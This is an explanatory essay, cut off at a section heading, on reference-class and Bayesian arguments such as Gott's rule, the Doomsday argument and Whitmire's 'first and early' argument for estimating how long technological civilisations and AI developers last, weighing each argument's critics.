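# Reference-class arguments about how long technological civilisations and advanced AI developers last

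## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Humanity is the only technological civilisation anyone has observed, and it is young. People who use reference-class arguments try to infer from this one case how long such civilisations usually last, by treating ours as a typical member of some larger group. Astronomers care about the answer because it affects how many civilisations they can expect to find in the Galaxy. People who study catastrophic risk care because the same arguments, if they work, can help estimate how long our own civilisation has left.

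In this literature, a technological civilisation is roughly a society that has electronic devices and can alter its planet's environment. Whitmire (2017), in *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, proposed a similar definition, under which our own civilisation is about 100 years old. A civilisation's age is how long it has existed so far, and its lifetime, usually written L, is how long it exists in total. We know our age, but we don't know the lifetime of any civilisation, including ours, so it is hard to infer a lifetime from an age without a second case to check against.

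### What has to survive

"How long does a civilisation last?" is ambiguous until we specify what has to survive: the species, its technology, its institutions, or a successor it builds.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years, nearly all of them without electronics, so the species could survive the loss of its machines. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) cites an estimate that over 99% of all species that ever lived on Earth are extinct. But Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, count humanity as the first species on Earth able to prevent its own extinction by technical means, such as diverting asteroids.

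Technology can fail while people survive. Wright and colleagues point out that survivors of a catastrophe short of extinction may rebuild, though they allow that the loss of knowledge and resources could be too great for large-scale technology to return. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated this kind of interruption. They ran ten possible futures for our civilisation for 1,000 years each, under rules for depletion, collapse, dormancy and recovery, and measured the share of the time in which technology was active (the "duty cycle"). It ranged from about 0.38 to 1.00. They acknowledge that they chose most of the parameter values by judgement, so the range is not a forecast. A society whose technology is inactive for about 600 years in 1,000 and then recovers has at least two defensible lifetimes, depending on whether the inactive years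 count.

Institutions are more fragile. Blanco and colleagues cite historical work estimating that past civilisations, in the historian's sense of societies such as Rome or Egypt, typically lasted a few centuries. The western Roman Empire, for example, ended as a state while its former subjects went on farming.

Wright and colleagues note that automation and artificial intelligence could keep a planet's technology working long after its builders had gone. Whether the civilisation has then survived depends on the definition used. Under Whitmire's definition, a society that machines have replaced has ended, because he counts only biological species. His reason for this restriction is that we would be atypical if most technological species were non-biological.

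Humanity is about 200,000 years old as a species but about 100 years old as a technological civilisation, so any estimate that scales with age will differ by a factor of 2,000 depending on which age is used.

### Reference classes and the mediocrity principle

Suppose a passenger wants to know the chance that tonight's flight will crash. She could look up the crash rate for all commercial flights, for this model of aircraft, or for this airline over the past ten years. Her flight belongs to all three groups, but their crash rates differ. Each group is a reference class, a set of cases of which she could treat her flight as a typical or random member. To use invented figures, there might be one crash per five million flights worldwide, one per two million for the model, and none in the airline's 300,000 flights. The airline's flights are the most similar to hers, but there are too few of them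 to reveal a risk that small, so their clean record doesn't show that the risk is zero.

A civilisation likewise belongs to many classes, and much of the dispute over these arguments concerns which class to use. The passenger also has records of millions of flights, whereas the only technological civilisation on record is our own, and its history is incomplete.

Reference-class arguments rely on the mediocrity principle, also called the Copernican principle, which is the assumption that we are typical of our reference class unless there is evidence to the contrary. Whitmire defends it with the example of the first radio pulsar, discovered in 1967, which pulsed every 1.3 seconds. Someone who knew of no other pulsar could have guessed that this period was typical, and would have been right. The many pulsars found later have an average period of about 0.8 seconds, and 1.3 is well within two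 standard deviations of that. The example is fair but not very demanding, because about 95% of randomly chosen members of a bell-shaped population would pass the same test.

The condition about contrary evidence is brief but important. Critics of the principle have observed that humans are not at all typical of objects weighing between 10 and 100 kilograms, most of which are things like rocks. Whitmire replies that the principle never applied to this case, because we already knew about rocks and so had contrary evidence. That is a good reply, but it means that anyone who uses the principle must first show that nothing we know suggests we are atypical. Wright and colleagues doubt that we can infer much about other civilisations from humanity, which they call "both an essential and misleading data point". Whitmire accepts humanity as the best guide available, and infers from our youth that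 technological species typically die out early.

### One ball from an urn

These papers use Bayesian inference to work out how much can be learned from a single case. The prior is the probability you give a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

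Take an urn of 100 balls. A coin toss has settled whether it holds 90 white and 10 red or 10 white and 90 red, so each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2. You draw one ball and it is white. The likelihood of that is 0.9 for the mostly white urn and 0.1 for the mostly red one, and therefore

$$P(\text{mostly white} \mid \text{white ball}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

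One ball raised your probability that the urn is mostly white from 50% to 90%. If you had good reason to think that only one urn in a hundred is mostly white, the same ball would raise it from 1% to about 8%. The ball multiplies the odds by nine in both cases, but the final probability also depends on the one you started with.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give an example in which a person takes the place of the ball. Alice has spent her whole life in a cell. She knows that she was born in Wales and that the USA exists, but not the population of either country. If she starts out regarding every possible Welsh share of the combined population as equally probable, her own birth raises her probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. Her arithmetic is correct, but it moves her away from the truth, because there are about a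 hundred Americans for every Welsh person. An American in a similar cell who reasoned the same way would lean towards the truth, so the method helps most of those who use it. It misleads the few in unusual positions, who cannot tell from their own evidence that their positions are unusual.

### Waking only for white

Balbi and Lingam (2023) change the urn story in *Beyond Mediocrity*. Someone else draws an unknown number of balls while you are asleep and wakes you only when the first white ball appears, so the ball you see on waking is white.

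If drawing can continue indefinitely, with each ball returned to the urn, a white ball eventually turns up whichever urn it is. Eventually seeing one therefore has a likelihood of 1 on both hypotheses, so the posterior stays at the prior of 1/2 instead of the odds shifting by a factor of nine as before. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

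The result is weaker if the number of draws is limited. If there are at most ten draws, and you never wake unless one of them is white, you would almost certainly wake with the mostly white urn, but with probability $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$ with the mostly red one. Waking therefore raises the probability of the mostly white urn to about 61%. With a limit of 100 draws, that probability is 50%, to within a thousandth of a percentage point. Waking is weaker evidence when more draws are allowed, because a white ball is then likely to turn up from either urn.

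Balbi and Lingam built the story to think about the origin of life, with habitable planets as the draws and a planet with life as the white ball. If life has probability $p$ of arising on each of $N$ planets, it arises at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. They began with a prior that spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude of $p$, then updated it on our existence. If the Galaxy has 10 habitable planets, $p$ is at least 1.5% with 95% confidence. With 10,000 planets, the lower bound drops to about 0.0055%. Our existence therefore doesn't support the common intuition that life must be frequent because there are so many planets. An optimist's prior, which favours high values of $p$, gave a lower bound of about 5% both before accounting for our existence and after, with 10,000 planets. A pessimist's bound stayed close to the tiny minimum value of $p$ they had allowed.

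Milder versions of the effect are common. Whitmire notes that a rock you pick up is probably not typical of all rocks, most of which are smaller, but may well be typical of the rocks people pick up. Similarly, the Sun is heavier than about 95% of stars, but he places it near the peak of the distribution for stars likely to host technological life. Lifetimes raise the same problem, because the question of how long civilisations last arises only on planets that currently have one.

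### Reasoning as an observer

Anthropic reasoning (unrelated to the AI company Anthropic) takes into account that evidence is available only where there are observers. Some of it is quite ordinary. *Against Self-Location* (2024) recounts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a motorist who predicts how fast different lanes will move by treating herself as a random sample of all the drivers on the motorway. Two competing general rules extend this reasoning to questions about how many observers exist.

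The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the principle that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the actual observers, past, present and future, in your reference class. Your conclusions can therefore depend on who you include in that class.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the principle that you should give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. If two hypotheses are otherwise equally probable and one implies twice as many such observers, that one is twice as probable under SIA.

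The language of sampling in these arguments describes our ignorance, not a real lottery that assigned people to their places in history. Brewer and colleagues compare it to a game show with a prize behind one of three doors. A contestant who knows nothing more gives each door a probability of one third, whether or not the producers chose the door by chance. A deeper objection is that ignorance about which observer you are may not justify any particular probabilities. *Against Self-Location* accepts the motorway case but argues that rationality does not require anyone to adopt SSA or similar principles in general, and it urges caution about strong scientific claims that rely on them.

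### Where L enters the Drake equation

The best-known use of a civilisation's lifetime is in the equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961 to organise a meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

Here $N$ is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that are detectable at a given moment. $R_*$ is the rate at which stars form, $f_p$ the fraction of stars with planets, and $n_e$ the number of habitable planets per system. The next three factors are the fraction of those planets on which life arises, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of those that develop detectable technology. The product of these six factors is the rate at which new detectable civilisations appear. Multiplying that rate by $L$, the average time for which they stay detectable, gives $N$, so doubling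 $L$ doubles $N$. In the same way, a shop that two customers enter every minute, each staying ten minutes, has about twenty people in it.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), a companion paper to the simulations of Blanco and colleagues, reports that Drake speculated that $L$ was about 10,000 years. It adds that nobody knows whether civilisations can last that long.

Because $L$ is an average, it can be very far from the typical lifetime. In Whitmire's example, 99% of technological species last 100 years and 1% last a billion years, so the mean is about ten million years. Common estimates for the other factors imply that a new civilisation appears about every ten years, which would put about a million civilisations in the Galaxy at any time. If every species lasted only 100 years, there would be about ten. Even a sound argument that most civilisations die young would therefore leave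 $N$ open unless it also ruled out a long-lived minority.

A civilisation may also exist for a longer or shorter time than it is detectable. *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026) suggests replacing the traditional definition of $L$, which is based on detectability, with how long civilisations exist, whether or not anyone could detect them. Abandoned satellites or solar collectors may stay visible long after their makers have died, while a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers is silent for part of its existence. The method of Blanco and colleagues gives a civilisation that is active 38% of the time an effective $L$ of 380 years out of 1,000.

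### Two things "AI developer" can mean

The question of lifetimes also arises for those who develop advanced AI, but the term "AI developer" is ambiguous. It can mean a whole civilisation that creates AI more capable than its makers, or one organisation, usually a company, that builds frontier AI systems, as OpenAI and Google do. It is safer to call the society an "AI-building civilisation" and keep "AI developer" for the organisation, because the two can end separately and for unrelated reasons. A company can run out of money, or a rival can buy it and keep its models running, while the rest of society carries on as before. An AI-building civilisation might outlast every company that now exists, or die out and leave working AI behind.

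The evidence differs just as much. Nobody has watched an AI-building civilisation from beginning to end, but many companies have opened and closed on recorded dates. The problem for an AI developer is therefore closer to the airline passenger's, where there are plenty of cases and someone has to decide which are similar enough to count.

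## Predicting how long something will last from its present age

The simplest reference-class argument about civilisations uses the one relevant number we have, our own civilisation's age, and needs no records of other cases.

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, while on holiday. As he later recalled in *New Scientist*, he had no special reason for coming at that moment, so he assumed that his visit was equally likely to fall anywhere in the Wall's existence. There was therefore a 50% chance that he was visiting during the middle half. At the start of that half, with a quarter of its history over, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He told a friend there was a 50% chance that the Wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott (1993)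 published the reasoning in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*.

### Gott's rule

Write $t_p$ for the age of something when you observe it, $t_f$ for the time it has left, and $T = t_p + t_f$ for its lifetime. The only assumption is that the fraction $t_p/T$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a 95% interval, leave out 2.5%, or one fortieth, at each end:

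$$P\left(\tfrac{1}{40} < \tfrac{t_p}{T} < \tfrac{39}{40}\right) = 0.95$$

If one fortieth of the lifetime has passed, 39 fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. If 39 fortieths have passed, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. Therefore

$$P\left(\tfrac{1}{39}\,t_p < t_f < 39\,t_p\right) = 0.95$$

More generally, the future is at least $Y$ times as long as the past whenever $t_p$ is no more than $T/(1+Y)$, so

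$$P(t_f \geq Y t_p) = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

Anything you come across at a random moment in its lifetime has a 50% chance of reaching twice its current age and a 10% chance of reaching ten times that age.

Gott's rule gives our 100-year-old technological civilisation between 2.6 and 3,900 more years with 95% confidence, a 50% chance of at least another 100 years, and a 9% chance of at least another 1,000. (Whitmire also starts from this age but uses a different argument.) Gott applied the rule to *Homo sapiens*, using an age of 200,000 years, and got between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, which implies a 99.5% chance of at least another 1,000. The two results are compatible, but the first is about how long technological civilisation will last and the second is about how long the species will.

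### The same rule from Bayes's theorem

A Bayesian calculation gives the same answer as this derivation if the prior probability density for a lifetime $T$ is proportional to $1/T$, even though the derivation seems to need no prior. This prior gives equal probability to any two ranges that span the same factor, so a lifetime of 100 to 1,000 years is as probable as one of 1,000 to 10,000. Statisticians call it the Jeffreys prior and use it when they don't know even the order of magnitude of a quantity.

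If the lifetime is $T$ and you observe at a random moment, the likelihood of any particular age up to $T$ is also proportional to $1/T$. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives $1/T^2$ for every lifetime longer than the present age. Scaling this so that the total probability is 1, we get

$$p(T \mid t_p) = \frac{t_p}{T^2}, \qquad P(T > N \mid t_p) = \frac{t_p}{N} \qquad (T, N \geq t_p)$$

For a civilisation aged 100, the probability of a lifetime over 4,000 years is 100/4,000, or 2.5%, which matches the upper limit of 3,900 more years. The prior has an infinite total if lifetimes have no limits, and P. Buch objected to this in *Nature*. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, agreed with Gott about little else, but did agree that this does no harm here, because the posterior adds up to 1.

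Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, pointed out that Harold Jeffreys had solved the same problem in 1939, using trams as an example. A traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town where the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, and the first one he sees is number 100. With the prior and likelihood above, there is a 50% chance that the town has at least 200 trams and a 10% chance that it has at least 1,000.

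A closely related problem in statistics is the German tank problem, named after the Allied analysts' use of serial numbers on captured tanks to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. The analysts had many tanks, whereas our own age is a single observation, equivalent to one captured tank. If $k$ tanks are captured at random and the highest serial number is $m$, the same prior gives a probability of roughly $(m/N)^k$ that the total is at least $N$. When the highest number is 100, the total that has a 5% chance of being exceeded is 2,000 with one tank and about 135 with ten.

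### Special moments and known lifetimes

Gott's rule applies only when something is observed at a random moment in its lifetime. Gott would not use it at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. He also would not use it to predict the future of the universe, because intelligent observers could appear only long after the Big Bang.

Gott's rule also fails when we already know something about lifetimes. Caves imagines a prisoner who knows that poison gas will fill her cell 30 minutes after a timer starts. She wakes to find that the timer reads 20 minutes, so she has ten minutes to live. Gott's rule gives a 95% interval of 31 seconds to 13 hours for the time she has left. In another of Caves's examples, a stranger is celebrating her 50th birthday. The rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Both odds are far too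 high, given what we know about how long people live.

Age can be irrelevant to how much longer something will last, even when its lifetime is random. If an excited atom decays at a constant rate, with a mean lifetime of 20 minutes, and has not decayed after 15 minutes, its expected remaining lifetime is still 20 minutes. Gott accepted that his rule does not apply if you know the decay rate, but maintained that it does if you don't.

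### Caves's critique

Caves thinks these cases are symptoms of a mistake in the rule's derivation, rather than exceptions to a sound rule. Suppose, for example, that half of all walls last 10 years and half last 100, and that people build them at random times. If you visit a random site at a random time, you are ten times as likely to find a 100-year wall standing as a 10-year one. Finding a wall therefore raises the odds that it is a 100-year wall from 1:1 to 10:1. You then learn that it is five years old. A standing 10-year wall is ten times as likely to be that age as a standing 100-year wall, so the odds return to 1:1.

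The Bayesian version of Gott's rule includes the second step but not the first, and would have put the odds at 10:1 in favour of the short-lived wall. When both steps are included, they cancel, and you learn only that the wall did not fall within five years. Caves shows that, in general, the correct posterior is the prior with lifetimes shorter than the present age removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one.

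Caves accepts one part of Gott's argument, that if you know something is in progress but not how old it is, you should think it equally likely to be at any stage of its life. But then you have no age to multiply by 39, so you can't predict how many years it will last. Once you know the age, Gott's rule follows only from a prior proportional to $1/T^2$, not $1/T$ as Gott believed. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, concludes that this prior is appropriate when you can't identify any time scale for the thing, and that Gott's rule is then the best available.

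That prior implies that the chance of ending in the next year is roughly one divided by the age in years. A 100-year-old civilisation would face a risk of about 1% a year, falling to 0.1% a year if it reached 1,000. If the risk instead stayed at 1% a year, its chance of lasting another 900 years would be about 0.01%, compared with 10% under Gott's rule. Falling risk is plausible for plays and magazines, since weak ones close early, but less obviously so for a society that keeps inventing technologies that could destroy it.

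Gott accepts the correction only if you know how lifetimes are distributed, and he says that we don't know this for intelligent species. In his analogy, your home town is probably larger than a typical town because people are more likely to live in large towns. But he argues that this does not change your estimate of the number of trams in your town if you have no idea how large towns usually are. His defence assumes that finding something in progress tells you nothing about how long things of that kind generally last. This is doubtful for walls, because a tourist would seldom see one if walls usually fell within a week.

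Bostrom argues in *The Doomsday Argument* (2002) that Gott's rule requires your moment of observation to fall within the lifetime of the thing observed, however long or short that lifetime is. A tourist could have come to Berlin before the Wall went up or after it came down, but nobody can observe their own civilisation before it begins or after it ends. Gott's assumption is therefore easier to defend for humanity than for the Wall that inspired it, at least for those who reject the self-indication assumption, which brings back the missing factor.

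Gott also cites an example from the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland. An astronaut lands on a planet of geysers, about which she knows nothing except that a clock beside each one shows how long it has been erupting. She should expect a geyser that started ten minutes ago to stop sooner than one that started ten years ago. Caves's scale-free prior leads to the same conclusion. Caves and Gott still disagree about whether we know as little about human civilisation as the astronaut knows about geysers.

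### What the successful predictions test

Gott tested his rule on the 44 plays and musicals that were running on and off Broadway the day his 1993 paper appeared. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his 95% limits, and the other four had passed their lower limits. He also tested it on the 313 heads of state and government in office that day. The rule was right for 295 and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided.

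Caves would expect a result this close to 95%, because the sample contained every leader in power on an arbitrary date, however long they had served. About 95% of such a group should be in the middle 95% of their terms. That doesn't mean a leader who has served for a particular length of time has a 95% chance of staying within the limits.

The intervals are also very wide, since the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one. *Cats* had run for 3,885 days in May 1993, so Gott predicted that it would run for another 100 days to 415 years. It closed 2,663 days later, which he counts as a success. The same rule also implies bolder predictions about long runs. Caves calculated that at the end of November 1999 it gave *Cats* a one-in-five chance of running for at least another 68.6 years, but the show closed 285 days later.

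Caves wanted a sharper test, so in 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. By Gott's rule, each of the six dogs over ten years old had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) reported that Gott thought the bet was biased against his theory and quoted him as saying, "I don't do bets." All six dogs had died by mid-2008, before any of them could have doubled its age.

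Gott objects that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and he expected his 95% limits to hold for at least 22 of the full 24. Both men can be right, because Gott is talking about the whole group and Caves about animals whose ages he knew. Caves could pick out the old dogs because he knew how long dogs live. Nobody knows whether a technological civilisation that is 100 years old is near the start or the end of its life. Gott's interval is a reasonable way to express that ignorance, but his success with plays and politicians doesn't show that it is accurate for civilisations.

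### The Doomsday argument

Gott's rule uses years, whereas the related Carter-Leslie Doomsday argument uses your birth rank, your position in the order of all human births. For someone alive at the start of this century, that is roughly 60 billion. According to Bostrom, the physicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the argument, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. Because the population has grown so much, a randomly chosen human is far more likely to come from a crowded century than from a sparsely populated one, so it makes more sense to treat yourself as random among births than among years.

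Bostrom considers a case in which the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Suppose ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and so on makes you 95% confident of the larger number. Under the self-sampling assumption, with all humans as the reference class, you are equally likely to have any birth rank from first to last.

| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
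|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 95% |
| Likelihood of your birth rank | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Posterior | 98.1% | 1.9% |

The likelihood is 1,000 times greater on the smaller total, so

$$P(\text{200 billion} \mid \text{rank}) = \frac{0.05 \times 1000}{0.05 \times 1000 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.981$$

If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and the total number of people ever born would reach 200 billion in about 930 years.

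Leslie stressed that the argument shifts probabilities and does not prove that the end is near. In this example it multiplies the starting odds of the smaller total by 1,000, so someone who began with a probability of one in 100,000 would finish at about 1%. He hoped that people who accepted the argument would work harder to prevent disasters, which would lower the starting odds.

Gott's version leaves out this kind of prior. Applying his rule to births gives 95% confidence that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more humans will be born. He also concluded that our chance of colonising the Galaxy is about one in a billion, because a colonised Galaxy would hold at least a billion times as many people as have lived so far. An optimist using Leslie's version could get a much higher probability by starting with a strong enough prior.

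Gott's rule predicts a much earlier end for humanity when it is applied to births instead of years. With 150 million births a year, applying it to births gives a 75% chance that humanity ends within 1,200 years, compared with 0.6% when it is applied to the 200,000 years our species has existed. The birth count depends on who counts as human, for instance whether machine descendants would.

### Whether future people can be in the sample

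Many people first object that they could not have been anyone born in the future, since those people don't exist yet. The philosopher Mark Greenberg made a version of this objection: "We are necessarily alive at the time we consider our position in human history." He took this to exclude everyone who is not alive now from the pool. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Has the Doomsday Argument been refuted?* (2005) adds that people often mistake a haphazard sample for a random one.

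Suppose a clerk is giving numbered tickets to a queue and will stop at either ticket 200 or ticket 200,000. If you are 60th in the queue, you will get ticket 60 in both cases, so your number is no evidence about the total. But if someone picks you at random from all the ticket holders after the clerk has finished, ticket 60 is strong evidence for the smaller total. If birth is like standing in the queue, your birth rank is equally likely under both hypotheses, and the prior of 5% does not change.

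In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, Bostrom replies that Greenberg's sentence is ambiguous. Anyone who considers the question at a certain time must be alive then, but it doesn't follow that you had to be considering it now. The argument also doesn't need a real lottery of births.

This reply removes the simplest form of the objection, but, as Bostrom acknowledges, it doesn't establish that we should treat our birth rank as a random draw. He imagines a Mr Simpson, who draws ball number 7 from an urn that holds either ten numbered balls or a million, and still insists that the odds between the two are fifty-fifty. We can correct Simpson by asking what he would have expected before he looked at the number. There was no such moment for birth rank, because nobody has ever known all the other relevant facts about humanity without also knowing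 roughly when they were born.

Bostrom tries to construct a moment when you don't know your rank. Suppose scientists announce that humans are one of a million similar species, so that you no longer know your rank among all intelligent beings, and later find that we are alone after all. You seem to have learned your rank, but you knew your rank among humans the whole time, so a sceptic can still reject the probabilities that the argument needs. Bostrom calls this a loose end. He rejects many of the published refutations, but he believes that the argument fails.

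### Turning the argument on itself

Peter Landsberg and Jeff Dewynne had helped to apply Gott's rule to Britain's Conservative government, which was 14 years old in 1993 and lost power within the predicted range. In 1997 they applied the rule to Gott's theory itself, and argued that the theory would probably be refuted long before humanity ended. As of 2026, Gott's paper is 33 years old, so his rule gives a 95% chance that the theory will be refuted within 627 years. The same rule gives a 200,000-year-old species only a 0.3% chance of ending in that time.

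Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, also called Gott's argument self-refuting. But Monton added a note in 2005 saying that he now thought it "mostly right" in the absence of other information, and he and Kierland wrote a paper defending it. It is hard to find a contradiction here. People might stop discussing a theory because they were bored with it or because everyone had accepted it, so a rule that predicts its own abandonment could still be correct. We also have long records of how scientific theories fare, so we are not in the state of ignorance that the rule requires.

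*The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a parody by the writer Gwern, predicts when the discussion site LessWrong will stop mentioning the Doomsday argument. There had been 44 mentions in the 16 years since the site was founded, so Gwern's median forecast was another 44 over the next 16 years, ending in 2041. The 95% interval for the end date ran from late 2025 to 2649. Gwern noted that a similar, earlier calculation by Alexey Turchin, counting from 1993, had given 2043.

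The method applies only when the observation is made at a random time. Gwern jokingly forbids the first person who replies to his post from repeating the calculation on the post itself, because the post prompted the reply and the reply's timing is therefore not random. For the same reason, Carter could not have used his own argument to predict how long people would discuss it. *The Copernican Principle* (1993), a humorous item written when Gott's paper was eight days old, predicted with 95% confidence that the theory would be dead by 20 April 1994. The forecast failed because the item was written while the paper was news, so its timing was no more random than that of a wedding guest trying to predict how long the marriage will last.

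### Evidence about actual hazards

One objection to using age or birth rank is that we can study the things that might kill us. Caves argues that a species' survival depends on how well it adapts to changes in its environment, and that ours probably depends mostly on what we do. Gott accepts that more information can give better forecasts. When his paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been President of the United States for 127 days, and the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms, along with the historical rates of death, resignation and re-election, gave 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared. Gott defends using age for intelligent species on the grounds that we have no comparable record of how long others lasted.

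But we can estimate the risk from asteroids or pandemics without knowing how long any other species or civilisation lasted, which is a strong objection to using Gott's rule alone. The objection is weaker against Leslie's argument, which includes all such evidence in the prior and then updates that prior. Gott gives the average lifetime of a mammal species as two million years, which implies about a 0.05% chance of extinction in the next 930 years. If we use that as the prior for the smaller total in Bostrom's example, the posterior is about 32%. Anyone who accepts the likelihoods therefore cannot dismiss the conclusion just because natural extinction is rare.

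Learning a birth rank raises the probability of the smaller total from 0.05% to 32%. A change that large is a reason to check those likelihoods again, since they rest on a disputed assumption about sampling. Even if the likelihoods are right, the result depends heavily on the prior. A prior of 1% for the smaller total gives a posterior of 91%, and a prior of 0.01% gives 9%. We would still have to study the hazards to choose between these priors.

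## Treating humanity as a typical technological species

Whitmire compares humanity with other technological species, whereas Gott compared the present with other moments in human history and Leslie compared us with other humans. Whitmire argues that if humanity is typical, most technological species die out within a few centuries of developing modern technology and destroy their planet's biosphere in the process.

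Whitmire's reference class is every technological species that exists now, anywhere in the universe. He assumes there are at least 100 or so, which he considers safe because the known universe probably has more than $10^{22}$ planets. But technological species could be rare even with that many planets. Balbi and Lingam point out that we may be the only intelligent species in the Galaxy, and that it is uninformative to call the sole member of a class typical.

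Whitmire's argument requires us to be typical in only two respects: we are the first technological species on our planet, and we are early in our use of technology. We could be unusual in many other ways. For example, technological dinosaurs that evolved in 100 million years on a Mars-sized planet could share both traits.

### Being first

Whitmire is confident that no technological species preceded us on Earth. "We'd leave a heck of a fingerprint if we disappeared overnight," he says in an account published by the University of Arkansas, and the geological record contains no such trace of an earlier species.

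He then estimates how many technological species Earth could produce in total. Climate models suggest that it will stay cool enough for humans for about another 1.3 billion years. Four-limbed animals first lived on land about 360 million years ago, and a technological species took that long to appear. The whole period available to land animals is therefore about 4.6 times as long as the time we needed. If the clock starts with the ancestors of primates, 60 million years ago, the ratio is about 23:

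$$N = \frac{360 + 1300}{360} \approx 4.6 \qquad \text{or} \qquad N = \frac{60 + 1300}{60} \approx 23$$

Whitmire treats $N$ as the number of opportunities for a technological species to evolve. With so many opportunities, it seems a coincidence that we are the first. He explains this coincidence with the hypothesis $H$ that when a technological species dies out, its biosphere usually dies too, so no second technological species evolves.

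Only extreme damage would prevent another technological species from evolving on Earth. If apes survived us, he estimates that one might evolve in about 7 million years, which is how long ago our ancestors separated from theirs. There would be time for this to happen as many as 187 times. Even if every land animal died, there would be time for it to happen several times, at 360 million years each. But if all oxygen-breathing life died, evolution might have to start again from where it was 2.5 billion years ago, and Earth would become uninhabitable before another technological species could evolve.

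Let $D$ be the observation that we are first. If $H$ is true, every technological species is the first on its planet, so the likelihood of $D$ is 1. If $H$ is false, Whitmire takes the likelihood to be $1/N$, as though we were equally likely to be any of the $N$ species. Bayes's theorem then gives

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + \dfrac{1 - P(H)}{N}}$$

He starts with a prior of 1/2, which reduces the formula to $N/(N+1)$. The posterior is 0.82 for $N = 4.6$, 0.93 for $N = 14$ and 0.96 for $N = 23$. Other priors give very different results:

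| Prior for $H$ | $N = 4.6$ | $N = 14$ | $N = 23$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 93% | 96% |
| 10% | 34% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 4.4% | 12% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |

Whitmire chose a prior of 1/2 to represent having no evidence either way. He thinks environmental hazards and human nature might justify a higher prior, but accepts that anyone who starts with a very low one will still find $H$ improbable.

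Whitmire's own paper gives good reasons to start the hypothesis at less than even odds. The worst extinction on record, at the end of the Permian period, killed about 96% of marine species and 70% of land vertebrates, yet life recovered within 5 to 30 million years. His example of something worse is the loss of photosynthesis in ocean plankton and rainforests, which would eventually use up the oxygen in the air. He acknowledges that this would take several thousand years and that humans would die out before it was complete. Some feedback would therefore have to keep removing oxygen after humans were gone. For the hypothesis to hold, all this would have to be the usual outcome.

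### Where the one in N comes from

The likelihood of $1/N$ for our being Earth's first technological species is also questionable. The first such species will find itself first whether Earth eventually has one or 14. If we consider Earth alone, our being first therefore tells us nothing about which of these is true.

A forum post, *Fermi paradox of human past, and corresponding x-risks*, makes the same inference as Whitmire and says that if ten civilisations appeared on Earth, we would have only a 10% chance of being the first. This treats us as a random draw from a group that includes future civilisations. Whitmire can't defend $1/N$ that way, because he rejects the Doomsday argument for including people who haven't been born.

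He could defend it with the class he started with. If inhabited planets are at many different stages, then at any moment some have their first technological species, some their fifth and some their last. A randomly chosen existing species would then be the first on its planet with a probability of about $1/N$, and the calculation would not have to include future species. But it would depend on how many technological species other planets produce and how old those planets are, and we have observed neither.

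It would also require every opportunity to be taken. Suppose a planet has 14 opportunities, each of which produces a technological species with probability $q$. There will be $14q$ species per planet on average, and the chance that a planet has at least one is $1-(1-q)^{14}$. Across many planets, the share of species that are first on their own planet is therefore

$$\frac{1-(1-q)^{14}}{14q}$$

When $q = 1$, this is Whitmire's 1/14. When $q = 0.1$, it is about 0.55, and the posterior for $H$ falls from 93% to 64%, even with his prior of 1/2. Whitmire's formula wrongly equates opportunities with species.

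*The Noonday Argument* (2021) criticises likelihoods of this form more generally. They are valid in some circumstances, but they count against any theory merely because it implies many observers. Someone who always used them could conclude that she was the only person in existence, since that would make her perfectly typical. Whitmire's formula has a similar tendency. If apes could replace us every 7 million years, $N$ would be 187 and the posterior for $H$ would rise to 99.5%. So the formula gives a lower probability that life will recover from our extinction when recovery would be easier. The self-indication assumption would remove this effect, because it gives $N$ times as much weight to a hypothesis with $N$ times as many species.

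### Other reasons we might be first

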